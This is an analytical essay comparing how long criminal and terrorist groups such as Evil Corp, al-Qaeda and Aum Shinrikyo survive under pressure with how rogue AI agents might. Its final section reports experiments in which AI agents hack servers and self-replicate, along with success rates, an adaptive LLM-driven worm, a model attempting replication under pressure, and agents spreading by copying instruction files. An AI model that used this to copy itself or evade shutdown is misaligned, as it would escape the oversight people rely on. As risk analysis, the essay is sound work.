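After giving up Dridex, Evil Corp got into victims' networks mainly through SocGholish, malware that spreads through hacked websites. A visitor to a restaurant's page, for example, sees a fake notice that the browser needs updating, and installing the update lets criminals into the computer. The Brussels Times reports that Europol links SocGholish to Evil Corp. In June 2026, police from four countries cleaned 14,971 infected websites, according to the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*.

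It is less clear how much this hurt Evil Corp. In 2022 Mandiant treated the people running the fake updates as suppliers to the Evil Corp members who attacked companies, and tracked the two groups separately. Proofpoint's *Sayonara, SocGholish* (2026) also connects SocGholish with RansomHub, a ransomware group with separate origins. Police may therefore have hit a supplier with several customers, who can look for other suppliers. Proofpoint tracks nearly a dozen clusters of criminals who use hacked websites in a similar way. It expects the police action to have little effect on one of the services that steered visitors to SocGholish. That service also works for other criminals.

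New websites to infect are also easy to find. The Dutch police say login details for 1.4 million websites have leaked. The cleaned sites equal about 1% of that number, though many owners will have changed their passwords by now, and the police arranged for others to receive warnings.

### What a safe haven supplies

In Russia, Evil Corp was free from arrest and could also rent offices, hire lawyers, set up front companies and go on holiday together. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, is a former senior officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. According to *Evil Corp*, after the indictments he provided senior members with security and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them.

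In return, the group worked for the state. The National Crime Agency found that before 2019, Russian intelligence services had tasked it with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries. According to the Treasury, Yakubets was working for the FSB as of 2017 (Claims Journal, 2019). Sophos considers the group's later ties to the state less clear, apart from Benderskiy's protection.

A haven protects people only while they stay in it. Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian who had worked with Yakubets in an earlier gang, avoided arrest for over a decade until Swiss police caught him in Geneva in 2022. An American court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. The host government can also withdraw its protection. In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil, saying it had acted at the request of the United States. Such cooperation largely ended when Russia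 invaded Ukraine the following month.

A rogue AI agent backed by a friendly government would have electricity, chips and legal protection, which would make it much harder to shut down. But its hosts would control the machines it ran on, so they could copy its weights or switch it off, and they would probably want something in return for their support.

### The search for bin Laden

Al-Qaeda once had a haven in Afghanistan under the Taliban, who ruled most of the country from 1996. The 9/11 Commission, the American government's inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, cites estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people trained in camps bin Laden supported there. The attacks killed 2,977 people, about 60 times the number in SB 53, and cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. Al-Qaeda therefore crossed the lower threshold for catastrophic harm, but before anyone had made a sustained effort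 to destroy it.

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. Bin Laden escaped through the mountains near Pakistan in December, and American forces did not reach him until May 2011. He spent his last years in a walled house in Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town. The house had no telephone or internet connection, so the United States, which could intercept phone calls almost anywhere, had no communications from the house to intercept. A courier carried letters to and from associates on memory sticks, and the residents burned their rubbish so that nobody could search it.

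The same measures made it very hard for bin Laden to lead. Nelly Lahoud, in *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), analysed nearly 6,000 pages of internal correspondence from files that American commandos took from the house. She found that he was out of touch with al-Qaeda for about three years after the fall of the Taliban. When he got back in contact in 2004 and proposed new attacks abroad, his associates told him how weak the organization had become. In letters that the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published in 2012, he complained about regional groups that used al-Qaeda's name and killed Muslim civilians against his wishes. He could send advice, but an answer might take months, and he had few ways to punish anyone who ignored him.

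The courier also led the CIA to bin Laden. Analysts spent years working out the courier's identity, and in 2010 they followed him to the house. Bin Laden might have lived longer without a courier, but he would not have been able to lead al-Qaeda from hiding.

### Al-Qaeda after its founders

Zawahiri took over al-Qaeda in 2011 and led it for 11 years. After the Taliban regained power in 2021, he moved to a house in central Kabul, where the CIA noticed that he regularly stood on the balcony. A drone killed him there in July 2022. The Taliban could protect him from arrest but could not stop an American missile. Yakubets is much safer in Moscow, because an American president is unlikely to bomb a nuclear power to kill the leader of a ransomware group.

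In August 2026 the UN team that monitors sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State published its 38th report. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* summarizes the team's finding that al-Qaeda's senior leaders remain marginalized and that it is unclear whether they can carry out attacks abroad. In Afghanistan, al-Qaeda seems to have become a kind of training service. Business Today's *UNSC says Pakistan hand in Red Fort attack that killed 15 people* (2026) quotes the team's previous report, which called al-Qaeda a "service provider and multiplier" for other armed groups there.

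Its affiliates are in very different condition. JNIM, the affiliate in the Sahel, launched an offensive across Mali in April 2026. It took the northern town of Kidal with Tuareg allies and killed the defence minister in a suicide bombing at Kati, near the capital, according to BolNews' *UN Report*. Lewis (2026), in *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says*, reports that a single hostage's ransom helped fund both the offensive and al-Qaeda's global network. That ransom was at least 100 times what the September 11 attacks cost, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason al-Qaeda has not repeated them.

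Al-Qaeda's affiliate in South Asia works in small, scattered cells. Zee News' *United Nations report links November 2025 Red Fort blast to AQIS* reports that the affiliate's leaders are believed to live in Kabul with Afghan identity papers. A UN team attributes the November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort to this affiliate. Mint's *Red Fort blast 2025 'officially attributed' to Al-Qaeda in Indian Subcontinent* reports that the bombing killed 11 people. The attribution may not be final, because the team's previous report linked the bombing to a different group, Jaish-e-Mohammed.

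### What the campaign cost

In 2021 the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated that the wars the United States fought after September 2001 had cost it about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans, and had directly killed around 900,000 people. Most of this had little to do with al-Qaeda, since the totals include the invasion of Iraq and two decades of fighting the Taliban. The project put the cost for Afghanistan and Pakistan alone at about $2.3 trillion. If only 1% of that went on hunting al-Qaeda (a share chosen for illustration), that would be $23 billion, far more than police have spent on any botnet.

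For that money, the United States and its allies seem to have greatly reduced al-Qaeda's ability to strike far from home, but they did not eradicate it. The last attack in Europe or North America that killed more than 50 people and was clearly connected to al-Qaeda's leadership was the London bombing of July 2005, in which four men killed 52. Attacks have killed many more people in countries where its affiliates fight wars. A truck bomb in Mogadishu in October 2017 killed nearly 600 people, and investigators blamed al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, though the group never claimed it.

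It is hard to say which factors mattered most. Airlines locked their cockpit doors, intelligence services shared more information, and many affiliates cared more about local wars than about the United States. Losing the Afghan camps must also have mattered a great deal, because al-Qaeda no longer had a place to select and train people in peace.

### How 648 groups ended

Al-Qaeda and Evil Corp are famous partly because they survived, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary group fares. *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a RAND study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, examined 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. It recorded each group's size, aims and ideology and assigned one main cause to each ending. At the end of the period, 244 groups were still active, 136 had splintered, and 268 had ended. The table shows how those 268 ended, with counts calculated from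 the published percentages.

| Main cause of the ending | Share | Groups (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% | 115 |
| Police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members | 40% | 107 |
| Achieved its aims | 10% | 27 |
| Military force | 7% | 19 |

On these figures, opponents forced about 126 of the 648 groups, or 19%, out of existence. That share probably underestimates how often a determined state succeeds, since some of the groups still active in 2006 collapsed later and others never faced much pressure. Assigning a single cause to each group's end is also a simplification. A group may negotiate because the police have already arrested half its members.

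Ideology made a large difference. By 2006, 62% of all groups had ended, counting those that splintered, but only 32% of religious groups had. Size also mattered, with groups of more than 10,000 members winning over a quarter of the time and those with fewer than 1,000 hardly ever winning.

### What happens when a group loses its leader

Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) covers 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. Price compared groups whose leader had been killed or captured with groups that had not lost a leader this way, and estimated how likely a surviving group was to end at each age. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that hadn't. The effect halved over a group's first ten years and may have vanished after about 20.

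Suppose groups with their leaders in place have a 4% chance of ending in any given year (an invented figure). Under Price's results, losing a leader would raise that chance to roughly 32% for a group in its first year and about 16% for a ten-year-old group, but a 20-year-old group's chance would stay close to 4%. Al-Qaeda was nearly 23 years old when bin Laden died and about 34 when Zawahiri did, so these results give little reason to expect either death to end it.

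Jenna Jordan had been more pessimistic in *When Heads Roll* (2009), which covers 298 cases of leaders killed or captured between 1945 and 2004. She found that groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than others. She and Price disagree partly because they measured success differently. Jordan checked whether a group was inactive in the two years after losing its leader, whereas Price followed groups for as long as they lasted and so counted slower declines. Both studies are also limited because the leaders whom states kill or capture aren't a random sample. If the groups whose leaders states can catch are already weak, some of the effect Price found would have appeared anyway.

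### How long an ordinary group lasts

Many books and articles state that 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year. Brian Phillips, in *Do 90 Percent of Terrorist Groups Last Less than a Year?*, traced the figure to a 1992 chapter by the political scientist David Rapoport, written before anyone had systematic data. In the later datasets Phillips examined, the share of groups that failed within a year varied widely but was always well below 90%. Typically it was about half.

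Much of the variation comes from how researchers define a group. If 100 groups form and 50 of them disappear after one attack, a dataset that includes all 100 shows at least 50% failing in the first year. A dataset limited to groups with several attacks excludes those 50, so groups seem to last longer. None of the datasets include groups that the police broke up before their first attack, so they all understate the true failure rate.

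Ransomware brands seem to disappear faster than armed groups. At the quarterly survival rate estimated from Check Point's counts for 2026, about 28% of brands would still be active after a year (0.73⁴ ≈ 0.28), compared with about half of armed groups. But an armed group has more reason to keep its name, because the name attracts recruits.

### Hiding or acting at scale

Bin Laden's difficulty was an extreme case of a general one. Jacob Shapiro argues in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) that leaders of secret organizations cannot simply trust their members to spend money and use violence as instructed, so they have to monitor them through messages, accounts and lists of names that an opponent can intercept or seize. In 1999 Zawahiri wrote to members in Yemen asking why they were buying a new fax machine when they already had two. The message became public because a reporter bought an al-Qaeda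 computer in Kabul after the Taliban fled.

A simple model shows how this limits size. Suppose that a plot involves *n* people and that each of them has an independent chance *p* of giving it away, by talking, by making a mistake or by informing. The plot stays secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose also that the harm it does is proportional to the number of people in it. The expected harm is then proportional to

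n · (1 − p)ⁿ

which is greatest when *n* is about 1/p. If *p* is 3%, the best size is about 33 people. With 19 people, the number of hijackers on September 11, the plot would stay secret about 56% of the time. With 100 people it would do so only about 5% of the time, and the expected harm would be less than half of what 19 people could achieve.

A safe haven works mainly by lowering *p*. If it cuts the risk per person from 3% to 0.3%, the best size rises tenfold, to about 330 people, and the expected harm also rises tenfold. This fits al-Qaeda's history fairly well. The group planned its largest attack while it had a country to train in, and Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast that killed 11 to AL Qaida's* describes how its South Asian affiliate now avoids large units and uses small cells that are harder to track. The weak part of the model is its assumption about harm, because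 some weapons let a few people do a great deal of damage.

JNIM operates at scale without much secrecy. The Malian army knows roughly where it is but cannot drive it out. An organization can be large without hiding, but only where its opponents are too weak to remove it.

The separate cells that Wijk imagined for rogue AIs would be on the hidden side of this trade-off, with few chips each. To train a stronger successor or run a very large number of copies, the agents would need to buy more hardware, use more electricity and deal with more people, which would give investigators more to notice. They might escape this limit if they could do serious harm with the few chips they already had, or if a government let them work openly.

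## Aum Shinrikyo and NotPetya: what large-scale harm required

Ransomware groups have little reason to seek mass harm, so their record is weak evidence about how hard mass harm is to achieve. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about five years trying to kill very large numbers of people. NotPetya, Russian malware released in June 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, much of it outside the country its makers were attacking.

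### A rich cult and an incurious police force

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the group had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. Estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion, though much of that was presumably land. Its senior members included a medical doctor and a man with doctoral training in virology, who ran the biological weapons program. Trained chemists worked on the chemical weapons program.

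Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse and later taught that the cult should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

By then the cult had legal protection. Japan approved it as a religious organization in 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which gave it tax advantages and made the police wary of interfering. That November, members murdered a lawyer who represented families of cult members, along with his wife and one-year-old son. The police did not solve the case until 1995. Japanese experts told US Senate investigators that year, in a report republished by FAS, that the cult regularly abducted former members and enemies off the street without police interference. They blamed this immunity for the cult's "delusion of invincibility".

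So Aum's years of preparation are no evidence of persistence, because hardly anyone was trying to stop it.

### Why the biological program failed

Aum tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1993 to cause mass deaths with biological agents. It spent heavily, built its own production sites and made hundreds of tonnes of liquid. Members sprayed it from trucks near targets including Japan's parliament and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, nobody became ill. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of disease.

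Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) give the most detailed explanation in *Aum Shinrikyo*, for which they interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek worked on the early stages of their study, so his account does not independently confirm theirs. Rosenau (2001) had already asked in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* why a group with such impressive resources failed, but apparently nobody had yet questioned the key members in detail.

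The first reason the cult's biological attacks failed was a lack of practical skill. Danzig told an audience that such work takes "a hands-on feel", according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a summary by the study's publisher, the Center for a New American Security. The head of the program had trained on viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never possessed a dangerous strain. Its production was also contaminated, its home-made sprayers worked badly, and the wind often carried the spray away from the targets.

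Secrecy made these problems harder to fix. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because a purchase might have led the police back to it. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and some of the cult's top leaders drove the trucks. They could not easily ask an outside expert what they were doing wrong. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS. This may help explain why Aum began mass production without evidence that its product was harmful.

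Even careless policing disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programs. In 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building weapons facilities on the land. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. Danzig and colleagues found that police action of this kind made the cult shelve its programs several times.

Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that if Aum had cleared one obstacle, the next would probably have stopped it. But he thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and a better-run group might avoid many of its mistakes. There is little evidence on how much each contributed. Bleek knew of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

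### Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical program came closer to what Asahara wanted, partly because the cult's chemists had the right training. In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult. Seven people died soon afterwards, an eighth died in 2008 without having recovered, and several hundred fell ill. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

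On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 dead and an estimated 6,000 people who sought medical attention. In 2011, CNAS counted 20 deaths from the Tokyo and Matsumoto attacks combined. Newer counts give 22, with 14 in Tokyo and 8 in Matsumoto. Most of the thousands who went to hospital in Tokyo were not badly hurt. The usual figure for severe injuries is about 50, including some people who later died.

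On these figures, the Tokyo attack killed or seriously injured between 50 and 64 people, so it probably just passed SB 53's figure of more than 50. That was still few casualties for a group with Aum's money and ambitions. A month later, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb and very little help, so killing 50 people doesn't require a secret weapons program. Aum failed to cause harm on the much larger scale it was attempting.

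The police probably limited the harm in Tokyo, though they may also have brought the attack forward. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces near one of Aum's sites, and the cult destroyed its stock of sarin. In March its leaders, expecting a raid, ordered the attack to disrupt the investigation, and members had to make a new batch in a hurry. Pressure that does not end a dangerous group can leave it less capable but, as with ALPHV, more willing to act.

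*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack happened in that time. This is some evidence that such attacks are hard to carry out, but few groups seem to have seriously tried, which could also explain why none occurred.

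### How long Aum lasted once the police acted

Two days after the Tokyo attack, about 2,500 police officers raided Aum's properties. Police arrested Asahara on 16 May, 57 days after the attack, and Japan revoked Aum's status as a religious organization in October. Dugdale-Pointon (2004), in *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation*, counts about 400 arrests since 1995. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

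Aum's weapons program therefore lasted only a few weeks once police made a determined effort to stop it. Concentrating the work in a small inner circle had kept it secret, but it also let police end the program with relatively few arrests. The cult's large buildings were easy to find, and it had no foreign government to protect it.

The religious organization did much better. Dugdale-Pointon reports that 155 of those arrested rejoined after their release and that about 2,000 followers remained in 2004. The organization survived because Japan was willing to let it exist as long as it was kept harmless. A government panel decided in 1997 not to outlaw the cult, and a 1999 law let the authorities keep watching it instead. Aum regrouped under a new name and renounced violence.

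Three suspects also stayed free for more than 16 years. Makoto Hirata gave himself up on the last night of 2011, and police caught Naoko Kikuchi, who was later acquitted, and Katsuya Takahashi in June 2012. They had avoided one of the biggest manhunts in Japan's history by living quietly under false names. Like bin Laden in Abbottabad, they could survive in hiding but could do little else.

### How NotPetya got out of Ukraine

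NotPetya looked like ransomware, but it was a tool for destroying data and gave victims no working way to recover their files. Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia in February 2018. Russia denied this and pointed out that Russian computers had also been infected (Fortune, 2018). In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The officers, none of whom has stood trial, belonged to a hacking group known as Sandworm, which had earlier cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine.

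The attack reached companies around the world in four steps:

1. Sandworm broke into a small Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that a great many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes.
2. On 27 June 2017 it used the program's update system to install NotPetya on the customers' computers.
3. NotPetya then spread by itself through each customer's internal network. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, and it also collected passwords from infected machines, so it could get into computers that had the fix.
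4. Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, and NotPetya followed those connections abroad.

WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) traces the infection of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, to a single computer in Odesa where M.E.Doc had been installed for a finance executive. Much of what outsiders know about Maersk's experience comes from this one article. A passage quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* describes NotPetya spreading from Ukraine to hospitals in Pennsylvania and a chocolate factory in Tasmania within hours.

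It is unclear whether Sandworm wanted this. A state attacking Ukraine's economy had some reason to hit foreign companies that did business there, but less reason to hit Russian ones. The most likely explanation is that Sandworm didn't much care where the malware went.

Nobody could have organized a takedown of NotPetya in time. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," a researcher at the network company Cisco told WIRED, as quoted by InsideHook. NotPetya needed no command server and made the computers it infected unusable, so by the time investigators understood it there was little left to shut down. It also had no off switch like the one in WannaCry, another fast-spreading worm, which a British researcher had stopped six weeks earlier by registering a domain name.

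Sandworm did need some time before the attack. The security company ESET found that someone had been tampering with M.E.Doc's updates since April, about ten weeks earlier. But staying unnoticed inside one small company for ten weeks is much easier than surviving a campaign by police and security companies.

### How firm the $10 billion is

The $10 billion figure is a White House estimate, which a former homeland security adviser to President Trump confirmed to WIRED. The White House seems never to have published the calculation behind it. The largest losses that companies reported were:

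| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million |
| Mondelēz (snacks) | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $129 million |

These add up to about $2.3 billion, or 23% of the estimate. The rest would have to come from smaller victims, Ukraine's government and businesses, and companies that depended on the ones NotPetya hit.

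The reported losses cover different things. Fortune describes Maersk's $300 million as the cost of replacing computers, but Maersk attributed most of it to lost business. Counting lost sales can overstate the damage to the economy, because the customers may buy from a competitor. The table may understate Merck's loss, since the company later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

The economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated the damage differently in *Pirates without Borders*, by comparing the profits of companies whose suppliers had been hit with those of similar companies. They put the customers' losses at about $7.3 billion, roughly four times what the suppliers lost, for a total of about $9 billion. Their method also has uncertainties and leaves out many victims, but it suggests that the White House figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

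The true total could easily be several billion dollars higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, since the six companies' losses alone exceeded that. Some of the loss may not count as property damage, though Merck claimed its loss under property insurance. There are no confirmed deaths. In dollar terms, NotPetya passed the lower threshold by a wider margin than the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare.

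### Recovery from one surviving copy

Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, reinstalling some 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. According to a WIRED passage quoted in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), staff found recent backups of almost all the servers, but not of the domain controllers, which determine which users may access which systems. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers that synchronized their data and were meant to serve as backups for one another, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once.

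One Maersk domain controller, in Ghana, survived NotPetya because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data to Britain, and none of the local employees had a British visa. According to Boing Boing's excerpt, a staff member flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk's 150 copies failed together because they shared a weakness and a connection, as Sality's thousands did. But one disconnected copy was enough to restore Maersk's system, which suggests how useful Segerie's single dormant copy of a rogue AI could be to someone with the hardware and staff to use it.

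### Persistence without great harm, and great harm without persistence

Sality survived about nine years of police attention, and its operator is known to have stolen about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. NotPetya did most of its damage within days and cost its victims tens of thousands of times as much. Theft and damage are different quantities, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap. Aum's weapons program lasted weeks once the police pursued it seriously, but Aum had already carried out an attack that probably passed SB 53's casualty threshold. The three fugitives lasted more than 16 years and are not known to have done any further harm.

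So persistence and great harm can occur separately, and they may even conflict. A botnet operator needs his victims' computers to keep working, preferably without their owners noticing anything, whereas NotPetya destroyed the machines it ran on. An AI agent that depended on stolen computers could likewise stay hidden by leaving them in working order, or damage them and lose its own hardware.

Two cases are too few to show how often persistence and harm go together, and these two are famous because they were extreme. Al-Qaeda, for example, has been both persistent and harmful. The two cases also do not settle whether persistence makes serious harm more likely, but it probably does, since an operation that survives can keep trying. Danzig was struck that Aum kept returning to its weapons after every failure, which it could do because the police did not stop it for five years. Sandworm, which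 was state-backed, had practised on Ukraine's power grid before it released NotPetya.

### Which of the obstacles AI might lower

Aum had money and motive, so its failures give some idea of what else a group would need. A capable AI might help with tasks that depend on knowledge and office work, but it would help less with materials and physical labour. None of the studies of Aum tests this, so the right-hand column below is a judgement about where help is plausible.

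| Aum's obstacle | Mainly a matter of | What capable AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Members lacked the necessary expertise | Knowledge | Could supply much of what is written down, and perhaps some of what people usually learn by practice |
| Only a few trusted people could do the work | Labour | Could take over planning and administration without adding people who might inform |
| Leaders exaggerated their progress | Organization | Could check results, if the AI's own reports were reliable |
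| The cult failed to get dangerous material | Materials | Little, as long as suppliers and laboratories control access |
| Production and delivery went wrong | Physical work, with some knowledge | Could spot some mistakes, but people or machines would still have to do the work |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group must clear five independent obstacles and has a 20% chance of clearing each. Its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If AI raises the chance to 80% for the three obstacles that concern knowledge, labour and organization, the group's chance of success rises 64-fold to 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 2%. Even if AI removed those three obstacles entirely, the two physical obstacles would limit the chance of success to 4%.

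Persistence also matters, because a group with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a group can learn from its failures and each failure may also alert the police. Still, the calculation shows why neglect was so dangerous in Aum's case, and why controls on materials would remain useful even if expertise became easy to obtain.

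NotPetya's makers faced hardly any of the physical obstacles that Aum did. They needed people who could break into a software company and write self-spreading malware, and their victims supplied the computers and networks. They contributed almost nothing but knowledge and labour, so capable AI could lower the barriers to an attack like theirs much more directly than to one like Aum's.

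## AI agents in tests and incidents, compared with human groups

People wrote NotPetya and chose when to release it. By the summer of 2026, AI agents acting with little human direction had broken into servers, copied themselves onto new machines and organized an attack involving hundreds of agents. But no public report up to December 2026 seems to describe an agent that found its own hardware, covered its own costs and kept running without human support.

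An agent would have to manage five tasks to last as long as Sality or LockBit. The human groups handled these tasks differently.

| Task | How human groups have done it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure: getting machines and keeping them running | LockBit had dozens of servers in eight countries; Sality ran on its victims' computers |
| Coordination: passing on orders and dividing up work | LockBit gave its affiliates a control panel; bin Laden used a courier |
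| Resources: paying for hardware and people | LockBit's core took 20% of each ransom |
| Evasion: avoiding detection and shutdown | Evil Corp kept changing the name of its ransomware |
| Adaptation: changing methods under pressure | Conficker's operators went from 250 domain names a day to 50,000 |

### Copying themselves onto new machines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides self-replication into smaller skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting the model up on new hardware, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of AISI's 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries at each task. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds on 7% of tries has about a 52% chance of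 at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). An agent on a real network might not get ten tries, since a failed break-in can alert the owner.

AISI's overall measure of this ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI tested the steps separately, so the task scores don't show whether a model could do them all in a row. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, but this may depend on the situation. Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure.

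Air and colleagues then tested the whole sequence. They put an agent on one machine and a vulnerable server on the same isolated network. A single prompt told the agent to break into the server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered queries. The larger Qwen model below needs two powerful GPUs, and the smaller needs one.

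| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% (0 of 47) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% (16 of 48) |

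Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so the Claude and GPT models could copy only Qwen's weights, which are public. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and succeeded in about 7% of all 124. The refusals were inconsistent, and people can train them out of a model whose weights are public.

The copies could make further copies. When Air and colleagues started from a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B and gave it a new target, it succeeded 9% of the time, and a copy made by that copy succeeded 6% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the 19% success rate for the first copy gives about a 0.1% chance of completing a chain of three copies. The smaller Qwen model did complete such a chain across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes and with no human intervention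 after the first prompt. This single success shows that a chain is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would work.

A 9% success rate can be enough for copies to spread, because their population grows as long as each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At that rate, a copy needs about 12 attempts to do this. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days before a company detects an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would produce about 22 new copies (240 × 0.09).

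To do that, the copy would need a large supply of servers as easy to break into as the ones in the test, each with powerful GPUs and room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test whether the models could find them.

### A worm that needs fewer GPUs

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, partly overcame this obstacle by building a worm around a language model small enough to run on one GPU. When the worm infected a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the lighter agent software, which sent requests to a copy of the model elsewhere on the network. The worm could therefore spread to ordinary computers and small networked devices.

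The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The paper puts the share of the network exploited at 73.8% instead of 70%, which matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified on average. The longest chain of copies reached a seventh generation.

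Older worms such as WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the flaws they used. The new worm worked out an attack for each machine it met. In the tests, it read published warnings about three vulnerabilities that had become public after its model's training ended, and it exploited all three. Before NotPetya spread, companies had about three months to install the fix for the flaw it used. A worm that can exploit a flaw within days of the published warning would leave them much less time.

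### What a defended network would add

Air and colleagues made their servers easy to break into. Each had one simple weakness and lacked the protections a real company would normally add, such as a web application firewall, a limit on repeated attempts or intrusion detection software. The servers also stored login details where a successful intruder could read them, which is rare in practice. The agent already knew which machine to attack.

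Guan and colleagues used a more varied network but put common vulnerabilities on every machine. Their 61.8% therefore measures how far the worm spreads when every machine is vulnerable. If, hypothetically, only one machine in ten had such vulnerabilities, the worm could infect at most about 10% of the network through them, though it might reach more with stolen passwords. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so their results are little evidence of how well it could evade detection.

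Both studies mainly measure how far copies spread, not how long they would last against people trying to remove them. Defenders could look for the transfer, since copying 119 gigabytes takes time and network capacity, and for a GPU running a large model, which is hard to overlook on a small office network. But at a company that works with AI, large transfers and busy GPUs are routine, so an extra copy might go unnoticed for much longer.

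### Copying the weights or copying the text files

Many agents can copy themselves without copying the model's weights. A typical agent consists of a model that a company runs, free software that lets the model use a computer, and a few text files containing the agent's instructions, personality and notes on what it has done. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, describes how agents built with OpenClaw, a popular free program of this kind, could spread by copying only the text files. The new copy would call the same company's model over the internet.

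| | Copy of the weights | Copy of the text files |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B | about 50 kilobytes |
| Hardware | one or more powerful GPUs | almost any server |
| What it needs to keep running | the hardware and electricity | a cheap server and access to somebody else's model |
| Who can cut it off | whoever controls the machine | the hosting company or the model's provider |

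The text files are more than two million times smaller than the weights, and an agent could upload them in about a second. It could start on a free hosting service. An agent whose owner has given it access to a server and a credit card already has most of what it needs, so current models could easily make a first copy.

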